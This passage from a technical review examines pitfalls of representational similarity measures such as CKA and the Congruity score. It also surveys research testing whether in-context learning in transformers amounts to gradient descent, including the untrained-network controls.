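In this example, two networks each use two neurons to represent four strings of opening brackets. The strings differ in depth and in the type of the innermost bracket.

| String | Innermost bracket | Depth | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | round | 1 | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
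| `[` | square | 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| `[(` | round | 2 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| `([` | square | 2 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

B's activations are A's turned through a quarter circle, and both networks have the same table of dot products:

$$XX^\top = YY^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 & -2\\ 0 & 2 & -2 & 0\\ 0 & -2 & 2 & 0\\ -2 & 0 & 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

Eight entries have a square of 4, so the numerator of CKA is 32. The denominator is $\sqrt{32}\times\sqrt{32}$, so the score is 1. In both networks, strings that differ in one property are 2 apart and strings that differ in both are $2\sqrt{2}$ apart, so RSA is also 1. Regression predicts either network's representations exactly from the other's.

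Suppose A's next layer reads A's first neuron, which gives the bracket type, to predict the matching closing bracket. B's next layer also reads the first neuron, which in B gives the depth, to predict whether one more bracket could complete the string. The layers containing these neurons hold the same information, but the two networks use different parts of it.

Comparing outputs would not always expose this difference. Suppose B also gets the bracket type from an attention head that bypasses this layer, and so predicts the same closing brackets as A. The two networks would then match in their predictions and score 1 on every similarity measure. Only an intervention could tell them apart, such as erasing the bracket type from this layer, which would ruin A's predictions but not B's.

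### Finding items that correspond

The measures require both networks to read the same inputs, as they do with the four strings in the example, because row $i$ of $X$ and row $i$ of $Y$ must come from the same input. A network trained on modular addition and one trained on English may have no inputs in common.

A network trained on text can sometimes process the toy task's inputs. For example, a researcher can give the same strings of brackets to a language model and the toy network. The results show how the language model handles artificial strings, but it may handle prose differently.

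Otherwise the researcher has to pair items through a variable that both kinds of data share, such as the number a token stands for, its syntactic role or its depth of nesting. For example, a bracket at depth 3 might be paired with a word inside three nested clauses. The researcher could then compare the average activations at each depth, but this can produce a spurious match.

Suppose there are ten depths and 512 neurons, and the activations in both networks are unrelated random noise. Regression on the ten averages fits perfectly, because ten points are far too few to constrain a map between spaces of 512 dimensions. CKA does hardly better. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another and nearly equal in length, so both tables of dot products have large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. For noise that is equally strong in all directions,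 the expected score is roughly

$$\frac{d}{d+n}$$

where $d$ is the number of neurons and $n$ the number of rows. That is 0.98 for ten averages, against 0.05 for 10,000 separate inputs. Real activations occupy fewer dimensions than noise, so the inflation should be smaller. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a debiased version of CKA, with a range from −1 to 1, that corrects for it.

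A subtler problem is that depth correlates with other quantities. Suppose a neuron in the toy network has average activations of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at depths 1 to 5, and a neuron in the text network has averages of 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. Their CKA is 0.96, but the second neuron might respond to the number of words since the sentence began, which tends to be larger at greater depth. Any two quantities that both increase with the pairing variable will match well.

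Shuffling the pairs, so that depth 2 in one network is matched with depth 5 in the other, reveals the problem with noise, because noise scores about 0.98 under every pairing. The true order still scores higher than almost every shuffled one when the similarity comes from sentence length, so to detect that problem the researcher has to compare depths among sentences of equal length, and likewise hold constant every other property that might vary with depth.

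Pairing individual items instead of averages tends to cause the opposite error. A word three clauses deep also has a meaning, a topic and a position, none of which the toy string has, and these differences lower the score even if both networks represent depth identically. *Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity* (2024) computes CKA between the activations of a single network, which estimates a person's pulse from video, on two datasets, and warns that the mismatch between the datasets can dilute the score with incidental features.

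The researcher also has to decide what counts as depth in prose, which could mean nested clauses, parentheses or quotations within quotations. Trying all of them and reporting the best match would make a chance match more likely. It is safer to choose the definition before computing any scores, and to report how much of each network's variance depth explains. If depth accounts for 2% of the variance in the text-trained network, a perfect match between averages concerns only that 2%.

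### Changing the score without changing the function

Even when the inputs are identical, similarity scores can be misleading. Davari and colleagues worked out how far CKA can fall when nothing that matters to the network has changed. Take a layer's activations, and make a copy in which some of the items have moved a distance $c$ in a single direction. If the next layer has no weights along that direction, it computes exactly the same values from both versions. Yet as $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

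$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert m_S\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of items that stayed in place (at most one half), $m_S$ is their average activation, $\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the average squared length of all the activations, and $D$ estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. When the shift is very large, the copy's table of dot products reflects little except which items moved.

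The same limit holds when the two versions differ in the position of a single item. With 10,000 items, the first factor is about 0.0001. If the outlier's activation originally had average length and $D$ is 25, the limit is about 0.0005. One item can therefore lower the score from 1 to almost 0, but only if it moves a long way.

Davari and colleagues confirmed this on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They took the activations just before the output for 10,000 training images, found the boundaries that separated the classes, and moved some of the activations in a direction that crossed no boundary. CKA between the original and altered activations fell to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier still classified more than 90% of the images correctly from either set.

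Next they retrained the network to keep its outputs while changing its CKA map, which is the table of scores between every pair of its layers. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when the training made all the layers look alike, and to 85.4% when it made them look different. They could also make the map resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot with a similar loss of accuracy.

High scores can also mislead. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on the correct labels with one that had memorised random labels and with an untrained one. The early layers had high CKA in both comparisons, although the networks detected drastically different features. This is probably because similar photographs produce similar activations in almost any network, at least before many layers have transformed them. Untrained networks are therefore a useful baseline here, as they are for claims about gradient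 descent in language models.

The retraining results show that a network's function doesn't determine its CKA score, but ordinary training isn't designed to produce a chosen pattern of scores. Davari and colleagues accept that some of their transformations may not arise in many applications. Outliers do occur naturally, however, and they cite work by Nguyen and colleagues that traced a block pattern in the CKA maps of large networks to a few dominant data points. A comparison between a toy network and a language model seems more exposed to this problem than most, because natural text contains odd items with no toy counterpart.

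Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together. Switching to a more local measure is only a partial remedy. In a test with two clusters of random points, moving one cluster away from the other lowered linear CKA to below 0.2, while RBF CKA with a very narrow range did not change. But RBF CKA with so narrow a range may capture only trivial relations between close neighbours. Local CKA also depends more on the exact items compared. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that local CKA on sets of 30,000 images varied slightly more from set to set than linear CKA did on sets of 10,000. Toy inputs and natural text can't be matched item by item, so a measure that relies on item-level detail is poorly suited to comparing them.

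### Features that dominate the activations

All these measures give more weight to whatever varies most in the activations, which may not be what matters most to the computation. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd or even. The networks learned both perfectly, and each property had its own output, so both were equally important.

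Lampinen and colleagues measured how strongly a network represented each property by predicting the network's activations from the property's value and computing the share of variance explained. In the last layer before the output, the easy property explained far more variance than the hard one. A plot of the two directions with the most variance showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy property, and almost no trace of the hard one. Someone who saw only this plot would think the network's computation was much simpler than it was.

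The network still represented the hard property. For each property, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the typical activations with and without it, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. This flipped the network's answer about that property without changing its answer about the other, unless the change to the activations was extremely large. A much smaller change was enough to flip the answer about the hard property.

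A short calculation shows what this does to CKA. Suppose two networks share an easy feature that accounts for 90% of the variance in each, and use the other 10% for two unrelated hard features. Regression gives 0.90. CKA gives

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.99$$

because it squares the variances. The networks would look almost identical although they have nothing in common in the harder half of their work. Ding and colleagues found something similar in practice, according to Davari and colleagues. CKA barely responded when they deleted low-variance directions from the activations, even when the deletion made it much harder to read out the information that the network needed.

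Difficulty is only one source of the imbalance. Properties present in 10% of the training examples accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, and properties learned earlier accounted for more than those learned later. Training the network on the hard property first narrowed the gap between easy and hard properties but did not close it. Lampinen and colleagues think part of the remaining gap arises because a hard property can be represented in more ways. The gap vanished when the network had learned the hard property first and they included the variance explained by every pattern of the four digits, instead of only the final odd-or-even answer.

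The order of learning can affect similarity scores when comparing models with and without pre-pretraining. A language model that first learned to match brackets may represent nesting depth more strongly than one trained only on text, even if both use depth in the same way and equally well. This difference would lower their similarity score. Conversely, a toy network and a language model could score highly because both strongly represent some simple property, such as the identity of the current token.

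The bias can also favour a property that is more complex or harder to learn. In transformers that classified strings of nested brackets, the simplest property, the type of the first bracket, dominated near the output, but maximum depth dominated at the end of the encoder, the part that reads the string. Image networks with residual connections sometimes represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. So a researcher has to measure the bias in each layer and can't correct for it with a fixed rule. *Learned feature representations* mostly concerns small networks trained on artificial data, but *Representation biases* (2025) cites similar biases in larger models trained on more naturalistic data.

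### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) show in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that whether a network does well without its low-variance directions can depend on the test data. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and tested whether the models could close brackets opened at least ten positions earlier. The first layer appeared to compute the depth at each position, and the second used that depth to find the most recent bracket still open.

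They then simplified the second layer's attention. One method kept only the few directions in which its keys and queries varied most. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. A second method, which replaced each key and query with the centre of a cluster of similar ones, had the same effect.

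Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified versions kept coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. Knowing only whether the depth is odd or even is often enough in a familiar string, where few brackets are open at once, but not when the model has to distinguish depth 7 from depth 9.

A simplified model can also generalise better than the original. Making the head attend only to its highest-scoring position produced a model that matched the original well on new patterns but did slightly better on strings nested more deeply than any in training. An explanation based on the simplified model would overestimate how well the original network generalises.

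They found a similar gap in four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. The models learned from Java functions, and the simplified versions were less faithful on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest effect came from a head that seemed to be an induction head. When they reduced its keys and queries to 16 directions, the model kept its original prediction for 75% of repeated words in Java, but for as few as 61% in the other languages. They found no clear gap for Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because other features of real code help predict the right bracket.

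Researchers often describe a toy mechanism through its few strongest directions because they can plot them. If they then look for the same picture in a language model, they may match only the part of the mechanism that suffices on familiar toy strings and miss the part that handles other inputs. Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified one head at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger gaps.

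### How Congruity works

A similarity score of 0.8 means little unless we know how similar two networks with the same mechanism would be. Sun and Toneva therefore compare the distance between two networks with the spread among different implementations of one mechanism. If the two networks share that mechanism, the distance between them should fall within that spread.

To get more implementations, they change parts of a network that play no role in the task. Such a change alters the activations but, by assumption, not the mechanism. Their algorithm, Congruity, then proceeds in rounds:

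1. Make two variants of the first network, $h_1$ and $h_1^*$, by altering components outside its circuit. Make $h_2$ and $h_2^*$ from the second network in the same way.
2. Record the activations of all four.
3. Add a point if $h_1$ is at least as close to its sibling $h_1^*$ as it is to $h_2$.
4. Add a point if $h_2$ is at least as close to its sibling $h_2^*$ as it is to $h_1$.

After $n$ rounds with a total of $s$ points, the score is

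$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the variants of the two networks are indistinguishable, each comparison has an even chance of earning a point, so the average is about one point per round and congruity is close to 1. If siblings are always closer, every round earns two points and congruity is 0. With nine points from step 3 and eight from step 4 over ten rounds, the average is 1.7 points per round and congruity is $1 - |1.7 - 1| = 0.3$.

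The distance between two sets of activations is the larger of two linear regression errors, one from the best linear map in each direction. In the formal definition, the maps may rotate and shrink vectors but not stretch them, so a perfect fit isn't automatic even with few inputs.

Ranking distances solves part of the problem with dominant features. Two networks that share an easy feature and differ in a hard one may be 99% similar by CKA, but Congruity can still separate them if siblings are 99.9% similar. Ranking helps less with harmless changes inside the circuit. If one network's activations contain a large shift that has no effect on its later layers, all its variants may contain the shift too, and the other network will look different only because it lacks the shift.

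Congruity can also be 1 when the two networks' sets of variants are plainly different. Suppose the variants of the first network lie close together in the middle of a wide cloud formed by the variants of the second. Step 3 then always adds a point, but step 4 may never add one, because two variants on different sides of the cloud are further from each other than from its centre. If it never does, the total is one point per round and congruity is 1. Reporting the two counts separately would reveal the difference.

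### Tests of Congruity

For the permutation task described earlier, Sun and Toneva wrote each program in a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and converted it into a network. For each program, they then trained other networks to respond to interchange interventions as the converted one did. These networks shared the program but varied in size, with 2 to 6 layers and 32 to 2,048 dimensions.

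One sorting program puts the numbers in order and checks that the gaps between neighbours are all equal, while one counting program replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and looks for duplicates. If siblings were the closer pair more often than not, the average score of 0.43 among the sorting programs means they were closer in about 79% of comparisons, and the score of 0.01 between sorting and counting programs means 99.5%. The score therefore reflects degrees of relatedness, at least among networks built to follow known programs.

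The IOI test used models trained on ordinary text. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each GPT-2 and Pythia model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the IOI circuit with the same heads' outputs on prompts where the names were swapped. They compared the variants on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models.

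That agreement is encouraging but not fully independent evidence, since the same circuit studies supplied the lists of heads to leave alone. The two families also differ in training data and tokenization, which could make their activations differ even if their algorithms were the same. Pythia-160M was unusually congruent with GPT-2 medium, as was Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but suggest that the name-mover heads of the models in each pair may have similar representations.

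Of the three comparisons, the one between part-of-speech identification and next-token prediction is the closest to comparing a toy task with natural data. Its average of 0.48 over all tokens is slightly higher than the 0.43 among the sorting programs. This does not show that GPT-2 represents the two tasks as more alike than two ways of sorting, because both sets of activations come from the same network, which probably makes them more alike whatever the tasks are. A comparison with an unrelated artificial task would show how much of the 0.48 comes from sharing a network.

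The differences between groups of tokens are more informative, because every group shares that background. Closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation scored moderately above average, while opening brackets and general punctuation scored only slightly above it. This fits the idea that the higher scores reflect syntax, since syntax largely determines where a bracket must close but not where a writer chooses to open one. However, Sun and Toneva do not specify how they paired part-of-speech prompts with tokens of web text, and the pairing can affect the result.

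### What the theorems guarantee

Sun and Toneva define a distance between mechanisms in which two mechanisms are close if every implementation of one is near an implementation of the other. They prove three results relating this distance to distances between activations.

The first is an upper limit on the distance between two mechanisms. This distance is at most the distance between the networks' activations, plus the spread of each mechanism's implementations, plus terms for how poorly the activations summarise the circuits and how much the outputs differ. Similar activations therefore guarantee similar mechanisms only when the spread is small. If very different networks can implement the same mechanism, for example because its description is very coarse, the limit is too loose to show that the mechanisms are similar.

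The second result is a lower limit on how much the mechanisms differ. If the activations are far apart, and neither the outputs nor the quality of the summary explains the gap, the mechanisms must differ. This guarantee weakens when a small change in the circuit can cause a large change in the activations.

The third concerns the comparisons in Congruity. When two mechanisms differ, siblings (implementations of the same mechanism) will usually be closer to each other than to an implementation of the other mechanism. This can fail if one mechanism's implementations are very spread out, or if an implementation of the other happens to be close to one of them.

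All three results assume that the two networks perform the same task on the same inputs. The permutation and IOI tests meet this assumption, but comparisons of part-of-speech identification with next-token prediction do not, nor do comparisons of a toy network with a language model when each runs on its own kind of data. Congruity may still be a useful score in those cases, but the theorems don't apply.

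### Knowing what lies outside the circuit

Congruity requires a list of components that don't matter for the task, but not an explanation of either network. Sun and Toneva point out that making this list is easier than finding a minimal circuit, because one can test components individually. Self-repair can make these tests misleading, though. Two heads that do the same job may each seem unimportant when tested alone, even though altering both could change the mechanism.

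If the list includes components that matter to the mechanism, some of the variants will have a different mechanism. Siblings will then be further apart, so two networks with different mechanisms may look congruent. If the list is too short, siblings will be nearly identical, so a separately trained network with the same mechanism may look different. A researcher can check for both errors by repeating the test with a longer and a shorter list.

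As Sun and Toneva acknowledge, the choice of what to alter also determines how closely two mechanisms must match to count as the same. If the variants differ only in idle heads, the mechanisms must match in detail, but all sorting mechanisms count as the same if the variants include networks that sort in different ways.

The list is hardest to draw up for ordinary text. Sun and Toneva note that a search for the circuit behind next-token prediction may return the entire model, which would leave nothing to alter. Instead of altered copies, a researcher could train several separate networks on brackets and several on text, then check whether a bracket network is closer to another bracket network than to a text network. Every comparison should use the same kind of pairing. Two bracket networks can read identical strings, which would make them look closer than any bracket network and text network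 could, so the researcher should give them different strings and pair those by depth as well. Any inflation from averaging over ten depths would then affect all the comparisons alike. A bracket network and a text network could still look as if they shared a mechanism if some other property, such as sentence length, rises with depth in both kinds of data.

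## Gradient descent as an account of in-context learning

The well-known claim that language models learn from the examples in a prompt by gradient descent shows why similarity scores need baselines. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, calculates how the loss changes with each weight, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, but in late 2022 two groups argued that it was closely related to gradient descent, one using toy regression tasks and the other using GPT-style models on ordinary sentences. When other researchers added controls, most of the support for the claim about language models disappeared.

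### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) uses linear regression as its toy task. Each prompt contains $N$ examples, which pair an input $x_i$ with an output $y_i$, and a query input $x_{\text{test}}$. A linear function drawn at random for each prompt generates the outputs, so the network has to infer the function from the examples.

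Gradient descent would start from some guess $W_0$ at the function and reduce the average squared error on the examples. One step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the guess by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top$$

and the new prediction is $(W_0+\Delta W)\,x_{\text{test}}$.

A linear attention layer can compute the same prediction. "Linear" means that the layer omits the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into shares that add up to 1. Let each token hold a whole example, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$. The layer updates token $j$ to

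$$e_j + P\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_V e_i)\,(W_K e_i)^\top (W_Q e_j)$$

Von Oswald and colleagues chose the matrices as follows. $W_K$ and $W_Q$ keep the $x$ part of a token and discard the $y$ part, so the attention from $j$ to $i$ is the dot product $x_i^\top x_j$. $W_V$ turns example $i$ into $(0,\ W_0x_i - y_i)$, which is the error of the initial guess on that example. $P$ multiplies everything by $\eta/N$. The $x$ part of the token then stays the same, and the $y$ part becomes

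$$y_j + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^\top x_j \;=\; y_j - \Delta W x_j$$

The query has no known output, so its token starts with $-W_0x_{\text{test}}$ in place of the output. It ends with $-(W_0+\Delta W)x_{\text{test}}$, the negative of the prediction after one gradient descent step.

For example, take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3, an initial slope of 0 and a learning rate of 0.2. One step of gradient descent changes the slope to $0.1\times(2\times1+4\times2)=1$. The prediction for the query is then 3, halfway from 0 to the right answer of 6. The attention layer gives the examples scores of 3 and 6, multiplies them by the errors −2 and −4, and adds the results to get −30. Multiplying by 0.1 and reversing the sign gives the same prediction, 3.

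### How closely trained toy networks matched

The construction shows that an attention layer could carry out gradient descent, but not that training would produce such a layer. So von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks, mostly with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. On 10,000 new tasks, the trained layer's predictions almost matched those of the construction. The rate at which its predictions changed with the query also almost matched, and for a linear predictor this rate reveals the function inferred from the examples.

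They recognised that different algorithms could produce such similar results, so they made three further checks. After they corrected for an arbitrary scale factor, the trained weights looked the same as the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights gave a network with the same loss as either. When the inputs covered a wider range than in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way. And when they applied the layer repeatedly, with each update scaled by 0.75, its loss fell just as it does over repeated steps of gradient descent. This is strong evidence that the single layer implements gradient descent, because the two match in their weights and errors as well as their correct predictions.

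The match weakened as the networks became more like ordinary transformers. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. They behaved more like a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also multiplies the inputs by $I-\gamma XX^\top$ at each step. This shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most, so one learning rate suits all directions better. With five separate layers, averaging the trained and constructed weights usually raised the loss. Adding softmax weakened the agreement, but it remained good.

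Even for toy networks, then, the answer depends on how finely we describe the mechanism. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts a proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best solution for such a network is a step of preconditioned gradient descent, which takes steps of different sizes in different directions. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) cites evidence from 2024 that transformers instead use higher-order optimisation, which also uses the curvature of the loss. All these methods count as the same mechanism if we describe it only as "improve a linear fit step by step".

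Text also does not put an input and its answer in one token. When von Oswald and colleagues put inputs and outputs in separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to match only one step of gradient descent. The first layer seemed to copy each output into its input's token, and the second to take the step. They hypothesised that in-context learning in language models relies on similar mechanisms, but expected their findings to explain only a limited part of it.

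### The same idea in GPT-style models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, took the idea to two GPT-style models trained on text, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Their argument also begins by dropping the softmax. Let $X'$ hold the representations of the demonstrations (the worked examples in the prompt), $X$ those of the query text, and $q$ the vector that the current token uses to look for relevant positions. The output of an attention head is then

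$$W_VX(W_KX)^\top q + W_VX'(W_KX')^\top q = (W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\,q$$

With no demonstrations (zero-shot learning), the head would apply $W_{\text{ZSL}}$, so the demonstrations act like a change to this weight matrix. Gradient descent on a linear layer also changes a weight matrix by adding products of an error vector and an input vector. Dai and colleagues therefore described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, meaning further training on the demonstrations.

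But the algebra alone doesn't make the change a step of gradient descent. In the toy construction, the value matrix computes the error of the initial guess on each example. Here $W_VX'$ takes the place of that error, but it doesn't have to measure an error, and the change doesn't have to lower any loss. The case for gradient descent therefore depended on experiments.

They compared prompting with an unusually restricted form of fine-tuning, which changed only the key and value matrices and went through the same demonstrations once, in the same order. The comparison covered six natural classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They used two scores to compare what happened inside the model under each method.

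The similarity of attention-output updates, SimAOU, asks whether prompting and fine-tuning push a layer's output in the same direction. If $h$ is the attention output at the last token, scaled to length 1, then

$$\text{SimAOU} = \cos\big(h_{\text{ICL}}-h_{\text{ZSL}},\ h_{\text{FT}}-h_{\text{ZSL}}\big)$$

averaged over layers and test items, where FT stands for fine-tuning. The similarity of attention maps, SimAM, is the cosine between the last token's attention scores under prompting and under fine-tuning. It uses the scores before the softmax and leaves out attention to the demonstrations, which are absent from the fine-tuned model's input.

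Average SimAOU was 0.186 in the smaller model and 0.225 in the larger one, compared with about 0 for random updates. Average SimAM rose from 0.338 before fine-tuning to 0.442 after in the smaller model, and from 0.355 to 0.434 in the larger one.

Dai and colleagues also reported that the model, when prompted with demonstrations, correctly answered more than 85% of the test items that fine-tuning had corrected. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because prompting was so accurate overall. On SST2, a set of film reviews, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no demonstrations, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with prompting. Prompting must therefore have corrected at least 75% of the reviews the model had misjudged without demonstrations, whether or not it works like fine-tuning. The gap between 73.9% and 92.7% is also a reason to doubt that the two procedures are the same.

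### Unrelated updates that score 1/4

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examines the scores on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and shows that scaling the outputs to length 1 before subtracting can make unrelated updates look similar.

Let $z$ be a layer's output with no demonstrations. Suppose prompting adds a random vector $r$ to it and fine-tuning adds another random vector $r'$, each $\sqrt3$ times as long as $z$. In a space with many dimensions, $z$, $r$ and $r'$ are nearly at right angles to one another. The squared length of $z+r$ is therefore $\lVert z\rVert^2+3\lVert z\rVert^2$, so $z+r$ is twice as long as $z$, and so is $z+r'$. After scaling, the update from prompting is

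$$\frac{z+r}{2\lVert z\rVert}-\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}=\frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}$$

and the update from fine-tuning is the same with $r'$ in place of $r$. Both now contain $-z$, which gives them something in common:

$$\text{SimAOU}=\frac{(r-z)\cdot(r'-z)}{\lVert r-z\rVert\,\lVert r'-z\rVert}=\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert\cdot2\lVert z\rVert}=\frac14$$

Without the scaling, the score is the cosine between $r$ and $r'$, which is 0.

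If each update is $m$ times as long as $z$, the same steps give a score of $\tfrac12\big(1-1/\sqrt{1+m^2}\big)$. Unrelated updates 1.25 times as long as $z$ would score 0.19, about the average that Dai and colleagues reported for this model, and very long ones would approach 0.5. The original comparison with random updates would not detect this effect if the update itself was drawn at random, because only one of the two vectors would then contain $-z$.

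Scaling did not account for the whole score in practice. Deutch and colleagues measured an average of 0.187 with it and 0.102 without it.

They also changed the attention-map score. The original compares whole maps, so two maps can look alike because neither differs much from the map produced without demonstrations. The revised score, $\text{SimAM}_\Delta$, subtracts that map from both before taking the cosine. It averaged 0.267, compared with 0.435 for the original.

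### The untrained-network control

A network with random weights has not learned to learn from examples, so if it scores as highly as a trained one, the score can't be evidence of a learned mechanism. Deutch and colleagues ran the comparison on a completely untrained network and on one that kept only its trained embeddings and layer norms (steps that rescale activations). The table uses the corrected versions of both scores.

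| Score and network | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output updates: trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Attention-output updates: trained embeddings only | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Attention-output updates: untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Attention-map updates: trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention-map updates: trained embeddings only | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
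| Attention-map updates: untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the trained network did better than both controls only on CB, a small set of items about whether one statement follows from another. On SST2, it scored 0.05, while the completely untrained network scored 0.09. These results remove most of SimAOU's value as evidence. A possible reason is that attention to the demonstrations can be written algebraically as a weight change whether or not the weights have been trained.

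For attention maps, the trained network scored higher than both controls on SST2, SST5 and Subj, so Deutch and colleagues' claim that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones is too strong. The difference on SST5 is large (0.31 against 0.05 and 0.03) and well beyond the variation between runs. The differences on SST2 and Subj are smaller, between 0.04 and 0.09, and less certain, because those scores vary by 0.02 to 0.07 between runs. Training therefore seems to bring the changes in attention closer to those of fine-tuning on at least one task, although a cosine of 0.31 is far from a match.

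The re-analysis covers only one model, and most of its tasks involve sentiment. Its scores rest on the assumption that every layer imitates fine-tuning, so they could miss a mechanism confined to a few layers.

### Layer causality

Deutch and colleagues also point to a structural difference, which they call layer causality, between in-context learning and gradient descent. When a model reads a prompt, the output of layer 5 can depend only on earlier layers, but a gradient descent update to layer 5 also depends on how later layers turn that output into a prediction. A single pass through the network has no obvious way to get that information back to layer 5 in time.

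They therefore tried a form of fine-tuning that respects layer causality. For each layer, it passes the attention output through the model's final layer norm and unembedding, as if the network ended there, and uses the loss of the resulting prediction to update only that layer.

This raised the average SimAOU from 0.102 to 0.167 and the average $\text{SimAM}_\Delta$ from 0.267 to 0.336. Both scores rose on every task except AGNews (classifying news articles by topic), where they fell. The original SimAM dropped from 0.435 to 0.283.

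It is unclear why the scores rose. The new procedure produces much larger gradients, and Deutch and colleagues couldn't rule out that this explains the gain. They also compared it with untrained networks given ordinary fine-tuning, but not with untrained networks fine-tuned one layer at a time, which might gain just as much.

### Comparing predictions on LLaMa-7B

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared outputs instead of activations. They gave the language model LLaMa-7B one to eight demonstrations from four natural classification tasks. They then fine-tuned the model on the same demonstrations for 200 passes at several learning rates and tested it without demonstrations.

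Their three measures were:

- accuracy, counting an answer as correct only if the right label was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary
- token overlap, the share of the ten most probable tokens that two predictions have in common
- overlap cosine similarity, which compares the probabilities of the shared tokens and divides the cosine by the square root of the number of top-ten tokens not shared. If six tokens are shared and the cosine is 0.9, the score is $0.9/\sqrt4=0.45$.

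They found a clear gap on all three. As a baseline, they compared prompted predictions for two orderings of the same demonstrations. These agreed with each other more than either agreed with fine-tuning. Prompting was generally more accurate, and improved faster as demonstrations were added. Increasing the demonstrations from eight to 512 raised fine-tuning's accuracy from 0.42 to 0.69 on AGNews and from 0.49 to 0.75 on SST-2. With a single demonstration, some version of fine-tuning nearly matched prompting's accuracy on every task, but it was a different version for each task, and its output probabilities still differed from those of prompting.

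They also found low overlap between most pairs of fine-tuned models, compared at different learning rates and stages of training, which makes the gap harder to interpret. Sun and Toneva's reasoning about siblings applies here. If two runs of gradient descent can differ this much, a difference between prompting and one run of gradient descent is weak evidence that prompting uses another algorithm.

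Shen and colleagues also argued that prompting differs from gradient descent because its result depends on the order of the demonstrations, whereas gradient descent on the average loss gives the same result in any order. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent does depend on order if it takes the examples one at a time, as it did in the original experiments. Shen and colleagues found such variants much less sensitive to order than prompting, but they measured sensitivity every 20 passes and found that it fell as training went on. Dai and colleagues made a single pass, so the test is weak evidence about their version of the claim.

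A further objection, that the toy construction's weights are much sparser than those of real language models, is weak. For a model of LLaMa's width, more than 99.99% of the entries in the construction's key and query matrices would be zero, and real models have far fewer near-zero weights. But rotating the residual stream would fill in the zeros without changing the computation, and von Oswald and colleagues note that only certain products of the matrices have to match.

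### Two claims under one name

These studies use "gradient descent" to mean two different things. In the toy account, gradient descent acts on a small implicit model, such as a linear function with ten weights, that the network does not contain as a separate object. In the account of Dai and colleagues, it acts on the language model's own weights. Deutch and colleagues call this the strong correspondence.

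A single attention layer can compute the gradient for the small linear model, because that gradient is a sum of errors multiplied by inputs. The gradient for a layer of the language model's own weights is far more complicated and depends on every later layer, but a layer can't use information from later layers during a forward pass (layer causality). The toy results therefore don't support the strong correspondence, and they aren't refuted by its failure.

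The networks also differ in how they were trained. Shen and colleagues point out that the toy transformers were trained only on sequences of regression examples, while language models acquire in-context learning from text that was not arranged to teach it. Even if some weights can implement gradient descent, and training on regression produces them, training on text may produce a different mechanism.

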